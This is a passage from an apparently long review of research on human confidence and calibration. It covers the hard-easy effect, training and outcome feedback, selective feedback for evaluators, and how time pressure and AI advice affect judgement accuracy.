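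The team then corrected 17 of its own random samples for both measurement problems. Before the corrections, overconfidence rose by 6.3 points for every 10-point drop in accuracy. Correcting only for the ends of the scale reduced this to 4.1 points, and correcting only for linear dependency reduced it to 4.2. With both corrections, the increase was 2.0 points, which was not statistically different from zero. At that rate, people would be overconfident by about 3 points on a test where they got half the answers right.

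These results are the main evidence that the hard-easy effect is largely an artefact, but they leave considerable doubt. The 95% confidence interval for the final figure runs from a rise of 4.7 points to a fall of 0.7, so the data are compatible with either a sizeable effect or none. The researchers urge caution because each correction relies on assumptions and because errors can accumulate. They also did not apply the corrections to the selected samples, where the uncorrected effect was larger.

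Their case against a general bias towards overconfidence is stronger. If people had such a bias, they should also be overconfident on easy tests. But the team found no study with randomly drawn questions in which people got more than 75% right and were still significantly overconfident.

### Why a rational person may look overconfident

In *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (2023), the philosopher Kevin Dorst questions whether poor calibration is evidence of irrationality. He distinguishes between how confident people are, how often they are right, and how confident they ought to be given their evidence. Calibration studies measure only the first two. To conclude that people are more confident than they should be, researchers have to assume that a rational person's confidence would match the share of answers that are right.

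A person can be miscalibrated without having made a mistake. Suppose an urn contains 60 coins with two heads and 40 with two tails. Someone draws a coin at random and will toss it ten times. You should be 60% confident that any given toss will land heads. But all ten tosses will land the same way, so you are certain to be miscalibrated, because the share of heads will be either 100% or 0%.

The example works because the tosses are not independent. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, had already shown that people who get no feedback on their answers should expect to be calibrated only if they regard the events as independent. They still thought the earlier findings of overconfidence were probably sound.

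Dorst argues that calibration can be evidence of rationality when two conditions hold. Before seeing the results, the researcher should have no reason to second-guess the confidence that the evidence supports, and should treat the answers as independent of one another. The first condition fails once the researcher knows that people did unusually badly on a test, because the test-takers did not know this when they stated their confidence. In the extreme case, the researcher learns that someone got every question wrong, even if 80% was the right level of confidence for some of those answers.

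To find out what to expect from a rational person, Dorst simulated an ideal judge who guessed how biased coins had landed and knew each coin's bias, which ranged from 50% to 100%. Even this judge showed a hard-easy effect. Average confidence was 72.7% on tests where the judge got 60% right, 75% on tests with 75% right, and 77% on tests with 90% right. Some of the low-scoring tests contained more coins with a weak bias, which the judge could see and allow for. The rest of the shortfall was bad luck, which the judge could not foresee.

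Dorst then gave 200 Americans 20 questions each, asking which of two large American cities had more people. Overall they were right 68% of the time and 80% confident. On the hard questions, which fewer than 75% of people got right, they were right 45% of the time and 75% confident. On the easy ones they were right 92% of the time and 85% confident.

Real people did worse than the ideal judge, although the gap was smaller than a comparison with perfect calibration would suggest. A version in which the judge makes random errors fitted the data better, but it hardly ever produced scores as low as those on the hard questions. Only 183 of 8 million simulated tests had 51.5% or fewer of the answers right. Luck on individual answers could not explain a score of 45%, because each question received about 20 answers on average. Dorst suggests the scores were this low because people's evidence about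 a subject can be misleading across many questions at once. For example, many people may think Seattle is larger than San Jose because they hear more about it, but San Jose is larger.

When Dorst allowed the evidence to be more misleading on some tests than on others, the simulated judge's results came close to those of the real participants. He had built this version before running the study but only realized that it suited the test after seeing the data, and he says the match should be treated with considerable caution. It shows only that reasonable people could have produced these results. The results also count against the theory that random questions remove overconfidence, because Dorst drew his pairs at random from the 20 largest cities and people were still overconfident by 12 points.

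### Meeting hard questions without knowing it

Whether people are irrational matters less to someone who has to act on their judgements. Dorst himself thinks calibration is a good guide to how wrong people's past judgements were, and therefore to how they can improve. An evaluator who is 75% confident and right 45% of the time will accept many wrong answers, even if the evidence justified every judgement.

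Of these artefacts, misleading cues matter most in practice, because they can affect a whole batch of questions and everyone who judges it. Asking more people does not help if they all rely on the same cue. Imprecise reporting causes real errors for anyone who uses the numbers, since they see only the confidence people report. Linear dependency can be ignored for new questions, because bad luck on one set does not carry over to the next.

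Some hard questions are easy to recognise. A person who has never heard of either city will say 50% and be well calibrated. Overconfidence is a risk when a question looks ordinary but the usual cues are less reliable. In the studies that Juslin's team reviewed, people were just as confident on the selected questions as on the random ones, even though they got more of the selected ones wrong. Lowering every confidence rating by a fixed amount would have improved calibration on the selected questions but worsened it on the random ones. The right correction depends on how hard the questions are, which someone has to find out, for instance by checking a sample against an answer key.

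Someone evaluating proposed solutions faces a slightly different form of the same problem. Dorst describes experiments in which people read single statements and estimated the probability that each was true, from 0% to 100%. When few of the statements were true, their estimates tended to be too high over much of the scale.

Suppose an evaluator believes that a source is right 75% of the time, and has a rough check that correct solutions pass three times as often as incorrect ones. If a solution passes, the odds that it is correct rise from 3 to 1 to 9 to 1, so the evaluator should be 90% confident. Now suppose the source attempts harder problems and gets only half of them right. If the check works as well as before, a solution that passes is correct only 75% of the time, or 50% if the source gets only a quarter of the problems right. An evaluator who doesn't know that the problems are harder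 will still be 90% confident.

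## What feedback teaches: trained students, weather forecasters and bridge players

Evaluators who learn how their earlier judgements turned out have a chance to notice that the problems have become harder. In Dorst's example of the two-headed and two-tailed coins, anyone predicting all ten tosses in advance is certain to be miscalibrated. Someone who sees each toss before predicting the next knows which coin it is after the first toss, and can predict the other nine correctly with certainty. Kadane and Lichtenstein reviewed more general theorems, which show that people whose probabilities are consistent with each other, and who learn each outcome before making the next judgement, can expect to be well calibrated in the long run.

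Real people do not revise their probabilities so perfectly, and they seldom learn every outcome. Psychologists have therefore tested the effects of different kinds of feedback in the laboratory.

### Summaries of past performance

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had participants answer 200 general-knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions. After each session, participants received their calibration curve, Brier score and a measure of their overconfidence, and discussed them with an experimenter for five to ten minutes. The experimenters never told them the right answers. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, call this perhaps the most intensive study of its kind.

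Participants became considerably better calibrated, and almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants already used probabilities well on some tasks before the training, so they had little to gain. Pulford and Colman (1997), in *Overconfidence*, object that the longer experiment had only 12 participants, all acquaintances of the experimenters, and that people never get such detailed statistics about themselves in everyday life.

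Three months to a year later, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested some of the trained participants again, on 500 questions about populations, distances and historical dates. *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980) compares these participants with untrained people and with eight experts, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, who had studied other people's calibration.

| Group | People | Correct | Overconfidence | Calibration term (0 is best) | Sensitivity to difficulty (1 is best) |
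|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12 | 68% | 6 points | 0.012 | 0.37 |
| Trained | 15 | 67% | −3 points | 0.006 | 0.30 |
| Experts | 8 | 75% | −7 points | 0.010 | 0.60 |

The trained group was the best calibrated. They said they were certain of about 10% of their answers and were right on 96% of those, while untrained people said they were certain of 22% and were right on 85% of those.

The last column is less favourable to the training. It compares how much confidence rose from hard questions to easy ones with how much accuracy rose. To avoid linear dependency, the researchers had sorted the questions in advance, counting a question as hard if, for example, the two cities had similar populations. When the trained group's accuracy rose by 10 points, their confidence rose by only about 3, no better than in the untrained group. The training had lowered their confidence without making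 it follow the difficulty of the questions any more closely.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff admit that the trained group may have stayed well calibrated only because they were lucky enough to get a later test about as hard as the ones they had practised on. The group scored 67% on both that test and their last training session, close to the 63% at which Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated they would be neither overconfident nor underconfident. The estimate for the untrained group was 78%, so untrained people might well have been better calibrated on an easy test.

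All eight experts were underconfident. They knew that people tend to be overconfident, and they overcorrected. Their confidence was the most sensitive to difficulty, but it still rose by only 6 points for every 10-point rise in accuracy.

### Learning the right answer each time

Outcome feedback is closer to what people get in ordinary life. Pulford and Colman read 20 Trivial Pursuit questions to each of 150 students, who had 30 seconds to write down an answer and their confidence in it. Each student got only hard, only medium or only easy questions. In half of the groups, the experimenter read out the correct answer after each question.

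Hearing the answers had no significant effect on accuracy, confidence or overconfidence. Whether or not they heard the answers, students with hard questions were overconfident by 13 points on the first five, 18 points on the next five and almost nothing on the last ten. Pulford and Colman suggest that students could tell how badly they were doing without being told the answers. That is plausible for this kind of quiz, because students who cannot name the flavour of Grand Marnier know that they can't, whereas on a two-choice question they can always pick an answer that might be right. Students with medium or easy questions were underconfident by about 10 points, and 20 rounds of feedback did not correct this.

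In other experiments, feedback reduced overconfidence in some cases and increased it in others. Stone and Opel describe a 1987 experiment by Arkes and colleagues in which people began with five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who learned their results became slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while the others stayed overconfident. In 1997, Stankov and Crawford found that outcome feedback on a vocabulary test made people more overconfident, presumably because they thought they were doing better than they were. Petrusic and Baranski found that outcome feedback improved calibration on a difficult task but not on an easy one.

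Stone and Opel propose that outcome feedback works as a rough form of calibration feedback, changing overconfidence to the extent that it gives people an accurate idea of how well they are doing overall. A run of surprising failures makes people less confident in general, which helps if they were overconfident and the next questions are equally hard.

In *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* (Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues, 2021), 69 doctors in their first year of general-practice training diagnosed 12 written cases, each with a different illness. Half of the doctors saw the correct diagnosis after giving their own. Both groups diagnosed just over 40% of the cases correctly, and feedback did not improve calibration. It lowered confidence mainly on the cases doctors got right, where those who received feedback averaged 5.9 on a nine-point scale, against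 6.5 for the others. On cases they got wrong, the averages were 5.1 and 5.3. The gap in confidence between right and wrong diagnoses was therefore 0.8 points with feedback and 1.2 without it. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, so it needs repeating, but it suggests that feedback made the doctors' confidence less useful to a colleague judging whether a diagnosis was right.

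### Learning the scale and learning the task

Stone and Opel wanted to know whether calibration and resolution are separate skills that people have to learn in different ways. They showed 100 slides of artworks, five a minute, to 84 students who had never studied art history. For each slide, students stated the probability that the work came from the later of two periods, such as the Renaissance rather than the Middle Ages. Half the slides were hard and half easy, judging by how an earlier group had done on them.

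The students then spent 45 minutes in one of three groups. In the calibration feedback group, each student saw their own calibration curve and discussed it with an experimenter for a few minutes, with particular emphasis on avoiding unjustified extreme probabilities. The environmental feedback group heard a half-hour lecture on the typical features of each period and could keep their notes. The third group did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged 100 new slides.

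| Measure, before and after | Calibration feedback | Environmental feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard slides: correct | 56% → 58% | 57% → 71% | 58% → 60% |
| Hard slides: overconfidence | 19 → 11 points | 18 → 18 points | 19 → 17 points |
| Hard slides: resolution term | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
| Hard slides: Brier score | 0.293 → 0.259 | 0.287 → 0.233 | 0.286 → 0.273 |
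| Easy slides: correct | 73% → 75% | 74% → 81% | 75% → 79% |
| Easy slides: overconfidence | 4 → −2 points | 4 → 11 points | 5 → 2 points |
| Easy slides: resolution term | 0.106 → 0.116 | 0.109 → 0.141 | 0.112 → 0.135 |
| Easy slides: Brier score | 0.187 → 0.176 | 0.177 → 0.152 | 0.175 → 0.153 |

Calibration feedback reduced students' overconfidence but did not change their resolution. They became less overconfident mainly by avoiding the ends of the scale. Students who had seen their calibration curves mostly gave figures between 30% and 70%. In the other two groups, the most common responses were 0% and 100%, which were generally also the worst calibrated.

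The lecture had the opposite effect. On hard slides, it greatly improved resolution and raised accuracy by 14 points. But it did not reduce overconfidence, and it nearly tripled overconfidence on easy slides. The figures in the table imply that average confidence rose by about 15 points on hard slides and 14 on easy ones, while accuracy on the easy ones rose by only 7. The students knew they had learned something but had no way to tell how much it would help, or on which slides.

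On the hard slides, students who heard the lecture improved their Brier scores significantly more than those who got no feedback, despite the overconfidence, so the lecture still made their judgements more useful to someone who has to rely on them. On easy slides, the two groups improved about equally.

Overconfidence may depend on how people learn a task. In a 1977 experiment, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff let some people study samples of European and American handwriting before judging new ones. These people got 71% right, compared with 51% for people who had no samples, and they were less overconfident. Stone and Opel suspect that the lecturer in their own study stated the features of each period too absolutely, which led students to expect to get nearly everything right, and that people who had to work out rules from samples expected less.

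More information can also raise people's confidence without improving their accuracy. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes a 1965 study by Stuart Oskamp in which psychologists and students read a case history in four parts and answered the same questions about the patient after each part. After the first part, they were right 26% of the time and 33% confident. Their confidence grew with every part, but their accuracy did not increase significantly, and by the end more than 90% of them were overconfident.

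In a 1992 experiment by Benson and Önkal, recounted by Stone and Opel, people predicted the results of football games. Those who received feedback on their calibration became better calibrated, but those who received feedback on their resolution did not improve on any measure. This suggests that resolution depends on more than using the scale well. Forecasters can learn from a low resolution score that they cannot distinguish the games they will get right from the ones they will get wrong, but they cannot learn from it what to look for. A 1988 experiment by Sharp, Cutler and Penrod did find that performance feedback improved resolution and left calibration unchanged. Stone and Opel think this came from the scoring method, since people who use more points on the scale can score higher on resolution without knowing any more.

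Outcome feedback can teach people the task itself when the same kinds of case recur. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* (Staal, Katarya and colleagues, 2023), medical interns diagnosed 20 chest X-rays, choosing each time from the same five options. Some interns got no feedback, some learned whether they were right, and some also saw an explanation of the correct diagnosis. On ten new X-rays, the three groups got 49%, 65% and 68% right. Their average confidence was 5.7, 6.4 and 6.4 out of 10. If we read these ratings as percentages, the interns without feedback were overconfident by 8 points and the others were slightly underconfident.

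Simple right-or-wrong feedback worked almost as well here as full explanations, though it had failed with the doctors in training and the Trivial Pursuit players. This is probably because each diagnosis appeared four times among the practice X-rays, so an intern who correctly named a collapsed lung could recognise the next one, whereas knowing the flavour of Grand Marnier does not help with other trivia questions. The interns' calibration improved largely because their accuracy caught up with their confidence, and the researchers say they cannot tell whether the interns also became better at estimating their own accuracy. Feedback did not improve calibration on difficult X-rays, but the test included only two of these.

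### Training professional analysts

Companies now sell calibration training. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested one such course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The online course takes three to four hours and combines video lessons with quizzes, after which people see the correct answers and a summary of their performance. It also teaches two techniques. In the first, people who are, say, 80% confident imagine choosing between winning $1,000 if their answer is right and winning it on a spin of a wheel that pays out 80% of the time. They should lower their confidence if they prefer the wheel and raise it if they prefer to bet on their answer. In the second, they assume their answer is wrong and think of reasons why.

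Before and after the course, the analysts took two kinds of test on the populations of large cities. In one, they judged 20 statements true or false and stated their confidence in each answer, from 50% to 100%. In the other, they gave a range for each of 20 populations, wide enough that they were 90% sure it contained the true figure.

At first the analysts gave ranges that were much too narrow, which is a form of overconfidence, and the course significantly reduced it. On the true-or-false statements, however, they were underconfident before the course and more so after it. If the course had made the analysts better at sensing how much they knew, their confidence should have risen where it was too low. Analysts who improved more on one test should also have tended to improve more on the other, but there was no such correlation. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the training mainly made people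 less confident.

Over the two tests combined, overconfidence fell from 21 points to 1, but this seemingly near-perfect calibration comes from averaging overconfidence on one test with underconfidence on the other. The course would have looked highly effective if the study had used only the ranges, and harmful if it had used only the statements. The study had no untrained group, so practice with the tests may explain part of the change. Still, the shift is unsurprising because the course dwells on overconfidence, tells people that they probably suffer from it, and has them look for reasons why they are wrong but never for reasons why they are right.

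In their daily work, intelligence analysts may instead need to be more confident. Kelly and Mandel cite an earlier analysis of over 2,000 forecasts by analysts, which were underconfident overall, perhaps because analysts expect more blame for a confident mistake than for a vague answer.

### Forecasters, bridge players and physicians

Some professionals get feedback for decades, whereas experiments last hours or weeks. The US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities to the public nationwide in 1965, and *Probability forecasting in meteorology*, a 1984 review by Murphy and Winkler, describes the very large sets of forecasts that researchers have evaluated since. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), Murphy and Winkler concluded that forecasters can give well-calibrated probabilities for both rain and temperature. In a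 chart of their data in Scott Plous's textbook, the forecasters' curve lies almost exactly on the diagonal, which represents perfect calibration.

*Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* examined samples of the Weather Service's rain forecasts and found them relatively well calibrated but somewhat lacking in resolution. The art-history experiment showed the same division. Forecasters can use their records to correct their probabilities, but they need to know more about the weather to pick out the wet days.

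In bridge, two sides bid before the cards are played, and the winning side commits itself to taking a certain number of tricks. In a 1987 study, the psychologist Gideon Keren asked players after the bidding how likely that side was to succeed. Experts were almost perfectly calibrated, while amateurs were overconfident. Bridge players learn within minutes whether the side took its tricks, and nobody can dispute the result. However, Kelly and Mandel cite earlier work by Keren in which good calibration did not carry over easily from one task to another.

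Physicians in an outpatient clinic did much worse. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (1981), in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, asked them to estimate the probability that patients had pneumonia, and their estimates were far too high. Plous plots these estimates next to the weather forecasts, and most lie well below the diagonal. Yet the physicians knew something about which patients were ill. They recognised which symptoms were better signs of pneumonia than others, took account of absent symptoms, and appeared to make correct use of how common the disease was.

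Feedback may not explain the whole difference, because the professions differ in other ways. Meteorologists are trained to state probabilities, as Stone and Opel point out, while most medical schools teach the signs of a disease without teaching students to turn them into a probability. Forecasters can also compare their own forecasts with the Weather Service's statistical ones. Finally, missing a case of pneumonia may do more harm than suspecting one needlessly, so some of the physicians' high estimates may have expressed caution rather than belief.

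### Conditions for learning from experience

The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguishes *kind* learning environments, where people get prompt, accurate and complete feedback on their judgements, from *wicked* ones, where feedback is late, missing or misleading. His best-known example is a physician in an early twentieth-century hospital who had a reputation for detecting typhoid by feeling patients' tongues before any other symptoms appeared. His predictions came true because he went from bed to bed without washing his hands and infected the patients. Each new case seemed to confirm his skill, so more experience could only have made him more confident.

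In 2009, Daniel Kahneman, known for his research on errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who had studied the intuitive skill of firefighters and other experts, wrote a paper on when to trust an expert's intuition. They agreed that it can be trusted only if some observable cues in the environment reliably go with certain outcomes, and the expert has had enough time to learn these cues, with prompt and clear feedback. They also agreed that an expert's feeling of confidence is no evidence that these conditions hold.

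Forecasting tomorrow's rain meets both conditions. Picking shares probably lacks dependable cues, since any such cue would soon lose its value as investors acted on it. Diagnosis often has dependable cues but lacks feedback, because a patient who recovers at home or goes to another doctor does not report back. In some fields, people who judge a solution may never learn whether they were right.

Calibration requires less than Kahneman and Klein's conditions, which concern the skill of telling cases apart. An investor with no working cue to which shares will rise can still be well calibrated by counting how many rose in the past and always stating that proportion as the chance that a share will rise.

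An expert's work can also meet the conditions in some parts and not in others. Kahneman and Klein pointed out that professionals do not always know which parts meet them, so they may be just as confident in judgements on which they have never had useful feedback. The limited transfer in the training experiments adds to this concern.

### Learning only about the solutions one accepts

Even prompt, accurate feedback can mislead people if they get it for only some of their judgements. In 1978, Einhorn and Hogarth explained how this lets people keep trusting their judgement when it is poor. An employer learns how well the people it hires do their jobs, but not how well the rejected applicants would have done. If most applicants are capable, most of those hired will do well, even if the employer chose them at random.

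An evaluator of proposed solutions can be in the same position. Suppose an evaluator receives 200 solutions and accepts the 100 most clearly written. People use these, and 80 prove correct. Nobody tries the other 100. The table shows three situations that would look the same to the evaluator.

| How clear writing relates to correctness | Correct among 100 accepted | Correct among 100 rejected | Evaluator's accuracy | False positive rate |
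|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear solutions are more often correct | 80 | 20 | 80% | 20% |
| There is no relation | 80 | 80 | 50% | 50% |
| Clear solutions are less often correct | 80 | 95 | 42.5% | 80% |

In the second situation, the evaluator does no better than a coin toss and rejects 80 correct solutions, and in the third, the evaluator does worse than a coin toss. But in each situation the evaluator sees that 80 of the 100 accepted solutions worked, and may take this as proof that clear writing is a sign of correctness. An evaluator who had given every accepted solution an 80% chance of being correct would appear perfectly calibrated.

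The feedback also gives the evaluator reasons to be stricter but none to be more lenient, because it reveals the wrong solutions they accepted but not the correct ones they rejected. Suppose the evaluator responds to the 20 visible mistakes by accepting only the 50 clearest solutions, and 45 of these prove correct. The success rate the evaluator sees rises from 80% to 90%, but 20 more of the 200 judgements are now mistaken, because the evaluator has rejected another 35 correct solutions to avoid 15 wrong ones.

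In *Feedback and the Illusion of Validity in a Medical Clinic*, Bushyhead and Christensen-Szalanski report this kind of selective feedback among physicians at an outpatient clinic. The physicians relied on chest X-rays to find out who had pneumonia, but did not order them for every patient who had it. They therefore learned which symptoms went with pneumonia among the patients they chose to X-ray. They preferred to base their judgements on these symptoms, although the symptoms that went with pneumonia among all patients were better predictors. If a physician believes that pneumonia patients have a certain symptom and X-rays mainly people who have it, most of the pneumonia cases the physician finds will have that symptom.

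In *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment*, Christensen-Szalanski found that the physicians ordered X-rays more often when they thought pneumonia was more likely. Most seemed to have a fixed probability above which they acted as if the patient had the disease, and this threshold differed widely among them. Two physicians in the same clinic could therefore have drawn different lessons from similar patients.

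A whole field can make the same mistake, because researchers learn about a disease from the patients whom doctors have diagnosed. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* uses simulations to show how this can happen. If doctors are more likely to recognise a disease in one kind of patient, those patients will seem more prone to it in studies of diagnosed cases, and doctors who read the studies will look for it in them even more. Consulting other doctors would not expose the error, since those doctors would have learned from the same studies.

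The remedy is to find out what happened to a random sample of the rejected cases. If the evaluator in the table had someone test 20 of the 100 rejected solutions, about 4 would prove correct in the first situation, 16 in the second and 19 in the third. This would be enough to tell whether clear writing was a good sign, but hardly enough to distinguish a useless sign from a harmful one. It requires 20 tests of solutions that the evaluator expects to fail, and someone able to do them.

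## Judgements made under time pressure

Testing rejected solutions takes time, and evaluators often have too little even to judge the solutions they are given. Some have a fixed limit, such as the 3 or 10 minutes allowed in a study of AI answers trained to win evaluators' approval. Others have no limit per solution but face a growing queue. People in a hurry probably make more mistakes, but it is less clear whether their confidence falls accordingly.

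### Half a second to compare two distances

Baranski and Petrusic used one simple task to study difficulty, speed and feedback. Two short lines appeared on a screen, one on each side of a central marker. Participants pressed a button to show which line was nearer to the marker, or which was farther, and then typed in their confidence.

Ten graduate students took part in the first experiment, which ran for five 90-minute sessions, two of them practice. One distance was 10% longer than the other on the easiest trials and 3% longer on the hardest. Five students had to respond within 450 milliseconds. An answer on time earned them a cent if it was right and half a cent if it was wrong, and a late answer lost them money even if it was right. The other five had no such deadline and earned a cent for each right answer. All ten learned after every trial whether they had been right.

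In the second experiment, 20 undergraduates made harder comparisons, with differences as small as 1%, and had no deadline. Half of them received feedback after each trial.

| Group | Correct | Confidence | Calibration term (0 is best) | Resolution term | Resolution as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline, feedback | 91.5% | 86.2% | 0.013 | 0.008 | 13% |
| Deadline, feedback | 77.0% | 81.5% | 0.011 | 0.024 | 17% |
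| Harder task, no feedback | 74.7% | 78.2% | 0.031 | 0.002 | 2% |
| Harder task, feedback | 74.0% | 83.7% | 0.023 | 0.013 | 9% |

The students with a deadline were right much less often than those without one but were almost as confident, and the small difference in confidence could easily be due to chance. On the hardest comparisons, accuracy was 80% without the deadline and 62% with it, while confidence was 78% and 75%. The deadline had much the same effect as harder questions in a quiz, turning slight underconfidence into overconfidence. The calibration terms hardly differ because they count underconfidence and overconfidence alike.

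According to the paper's abstract, resolution fell when judgements were harder and when people had to make them faster. The data support only the first claim. Among students with a deadline, resolution was 26% of its maximum on the easiest comparisons and 6% on the hardest. The second claim conflicts with the paper's table and text, where resolution was three times as high with the deadline as without it.

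Much of that difference arises because people who make few mistakes have few wrong answers for their confidence to distinguish from right ones. Resolution cannot exceed the variance of the outcomes, which is 0.078 when 91.5% of answers are right and 0.177 when 77% are. As a share of that maximum, the advantage of the students with a deadline shrinks to 17% against 13%, and it disappears on the hardest comparisons. These students were also better at recognising when they were guessing. When they said 50%, they were right about half the time, whereas the unhurried students who said 50% were usually right.

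The figures also leave out every trial on which a student gave a confidence below 50%. Students without a deadline did this on about 2% of trials (153 of about 7,200), and those with a deadline did it on 18% (about 1,330). The hurried group's accuracy across all trials was therefore lower than 77%, but its members often caught their own errors. They were able to because the deadline applied only to the button press, and they could take as long as they liked to rate their confidence. An evaluator whose time runs out before the confidence rating doesn't have this chance to catch errors.

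Baranski and Petrusic suspected that the hurried students had good resolution because they made many errors and heard about each one. The second experiment supports this. Difficulty alone did not help, since people without feedback had almost no resolution (0.002). Feedback raised it to 0.013 but had no significant effect on accuracy or calibration. Stone and Opel's calibration feedback improved calibration but not resolution among students judging artworks. People told whether each answer was right may learn which feelings of certainty to trust, while people given a summary can learn only to be less certain overall. This pattern is not firm, because Baranski and Petrusic found in other work that feedback after each trial did improve calibration on a difficult task.

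Feedback also did not correct an illusion. When two lines were far from the marker and the right-hand one was slightly farther out, participants judged the distances correctly only 26% of the time, with 78% confidence, and their accuracy fell as their confidence rose. The effect was equally large in people who were told after every trial whether they were right.

### How far this resembles judging a solution

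Like a participant in the line task, an evaluator who accepts or rejects a solution makes a two-way choice and can attach a confidence to it. The line task otherwise has little in common with evaluation, because participants judged their own answers, saw everything they needed at a glance, and made hundreds of similar choices. The first experiment also had only five people in each group. The numbers are therefore a poor guide to how well someone would judge a legal argument in three minutes.

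More time can also reveal a mistake that a hurried reader of a proof would not have reached, which is different from making an impression more precise, as looking longer at two lines does. Suppose 75% of solutions are correct, and each incorrect one has a single error, equally likely to be in any of its ten steps. An evaluator who recognises an error on reading it has time for only four steps, and accepts the solution if they look sound. The false positive rate will be 60%, and the evaluator should be 83% confident in a solution that passes. With time for eight steps, the false positive rate falls to 20% and the justified confidence rises to 94%.

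A calibrated evaluator would therefore be less confident after a shorter reading. The line experiment suggests that people may not make this adjustment, but the students faced the same deadline on every trial, so they had no slower judgements of their own to compare with.

### What people do with a few more minutes

*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) used a task closer to evaluation. More than 800 people judged how likely statements were to be true. Some were Fermi comparisons, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, which call for a rough estimate. Others were claims by American politicians and journalists, and the researchers scored people's judgements of these against the verdicts of professional fact-checkers.

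Participants gave a first probability for a Fermi comparison within 15 seconds. They then had another 60 seconds to revise it, and another 180 after that. For the political claims, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds, and participants could use a search engine. They could finish early.

First judgements were often 50%. With more time, people moved towards 0% or 100%, and those who started out confident were less likely to change their minds. Final judgements were significantly more accurate than first judgements, but the improvement was smaller than the researchers had hoped. They recommended that future studies use tasks that need more thought and research, and where a little extra work makes an answer slightly better, because people are reluctant to do work that is unlikely to help.

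Evans and colleagues did not report calibration, but their test of how well computer programs could predict a person's final judgement provides some evidence about it. For comparison, they included a rule that always predicts the true answer with certainty. The mean squared error of that rule is the Brier score of the people's own judgements. It was 0.216 for the Fermi comparisons and 0.242 for the political claims, only slightly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

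Another rule predicted that everyone would say 50%. Its error, about 0.138 on both tasks, measures how far people's probabilities lay from the middle of the scale. When a perfectly calibrated person gives a probability f, the expected squared error is

f(1 − f) = 0.25 − (f − 0.5)²

so a calibrated person whose probabilities were this widely spread would have a Brier score of about 0.25 − 0.138 = 0.112. The participants' scores were about twice that. Even after several minutes, and in one task with a search engine, their probabilities were much too extreme.

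The participants were volunteers who wanted to improve their probability judgements, so lack of interest is an unlikely explanation. Some may have disagreed with the fact-checkers for good reasons, but that could not explain the Fermi results. There are no matching figures for the first judgements, so it is unclear whether the extra minutes improved or worsened calibration. The extra time did make people more confident, and someone who moves from 50% to 90% must become much more accurate to justify the change. The data are also noisy because half of the participants answered five questions or fewer on each task.

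### Imposed deadlines and chosen time

Researchers who set time limits can compare judgements made with more and less time on the same kind of question. When people choose their own pace, they spend longest on the questions they find hard, so their slow judgements can be worse than their fast ones.

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, showed 136 laypeople photographs of the sort found in small legal disputes, such as damaged cars, spoiled food and receipts. Each person judged 20 images, half real and half AI-generated, at their own pace. They were right 64.8% of the time, excluding the 5% of trials on which they said they were unsure. The researchers then sorted the responses by how long each had taken.

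| Responses | Median time | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest fifth | 12 seconds | 72.0% |
| Second fifth | 25 seconds | 66.6% |
| Middle fifth | 42 seconds | 64.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 68 seconds | 60.8% |
| Slowest fifth | 123 seconds | 60.6% |

Tan and colleagues interpret a long response as a sign that the person cannot tell whether the image is fake, and doubt that more thought would help. Their interpretation is plausible, because the images varied widely in difficulty. People recognised 93% of the fakes from one image generator and 48.5% of those from another, which is no better than guessing. But their doubt about more thought does not follow from the table. Suppose people are right about easy images 75% of the time after ten seconds and 80% after a minute, and about hard images 50% and 60% of the time. If they spend ten seconds on the easy images and a minute on the hard ones, their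 fast answers will be 75% correct and their slow ones 60%, even though extra time helps with both kinds of image. With equal numbers of easy and hard images, a ten-second limit would lower their overall accuracy from 67.5% to 62.5%.

The table also combines results from different people and different images, so part of the decline may come from slow participants who were less skilled. An experiment would need to assign the time at random to measure the effect of an extra minute.

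When evaluators can choose how long to take, their response time can still be a useful sign of difficulty for someone who has to rely on them. If one evaluator accepts a solution at once and another accepts a similar one after long hesitation, the second acceptance probably deserves less trust. A strict deadline removes this sign. In Baranski and Petrusic's first experiment, unhurried students took longer over comparisons they were less sure of, and longer over their wrong answers than their right ones. Among students with a deadline, response times were about the same for right and wrong answers and showed no consistent relation to confidence.

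People can also be overconfident when they choose their own pace. Tan and colleagues converted participants' ratings into probabilities. On that scale, average confidence was about 85%, some 20 percentage points above accuracy.

### Hurried people with AI advice

An evaluator who is short of time can defer to another source's judgement. Researchers can measure this in experiments on AI advice by having participants record their own judgement before they see the AI's.

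In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people who work in pathology, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, the participants judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. About half of the AI's estimates were highly accurate, and the rest contained substantial errors. In each round, participants judged half of the images with a 10-second countdown.

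The countdown made participants rely more on the AI. On a scale where 0 means ignoring its estimate and 1 means adopting it, average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a companion paper, reports that their confidence hardly changed, averaging 3.65 without the countdown and 3.63 with it on a scale from 1 to 5.

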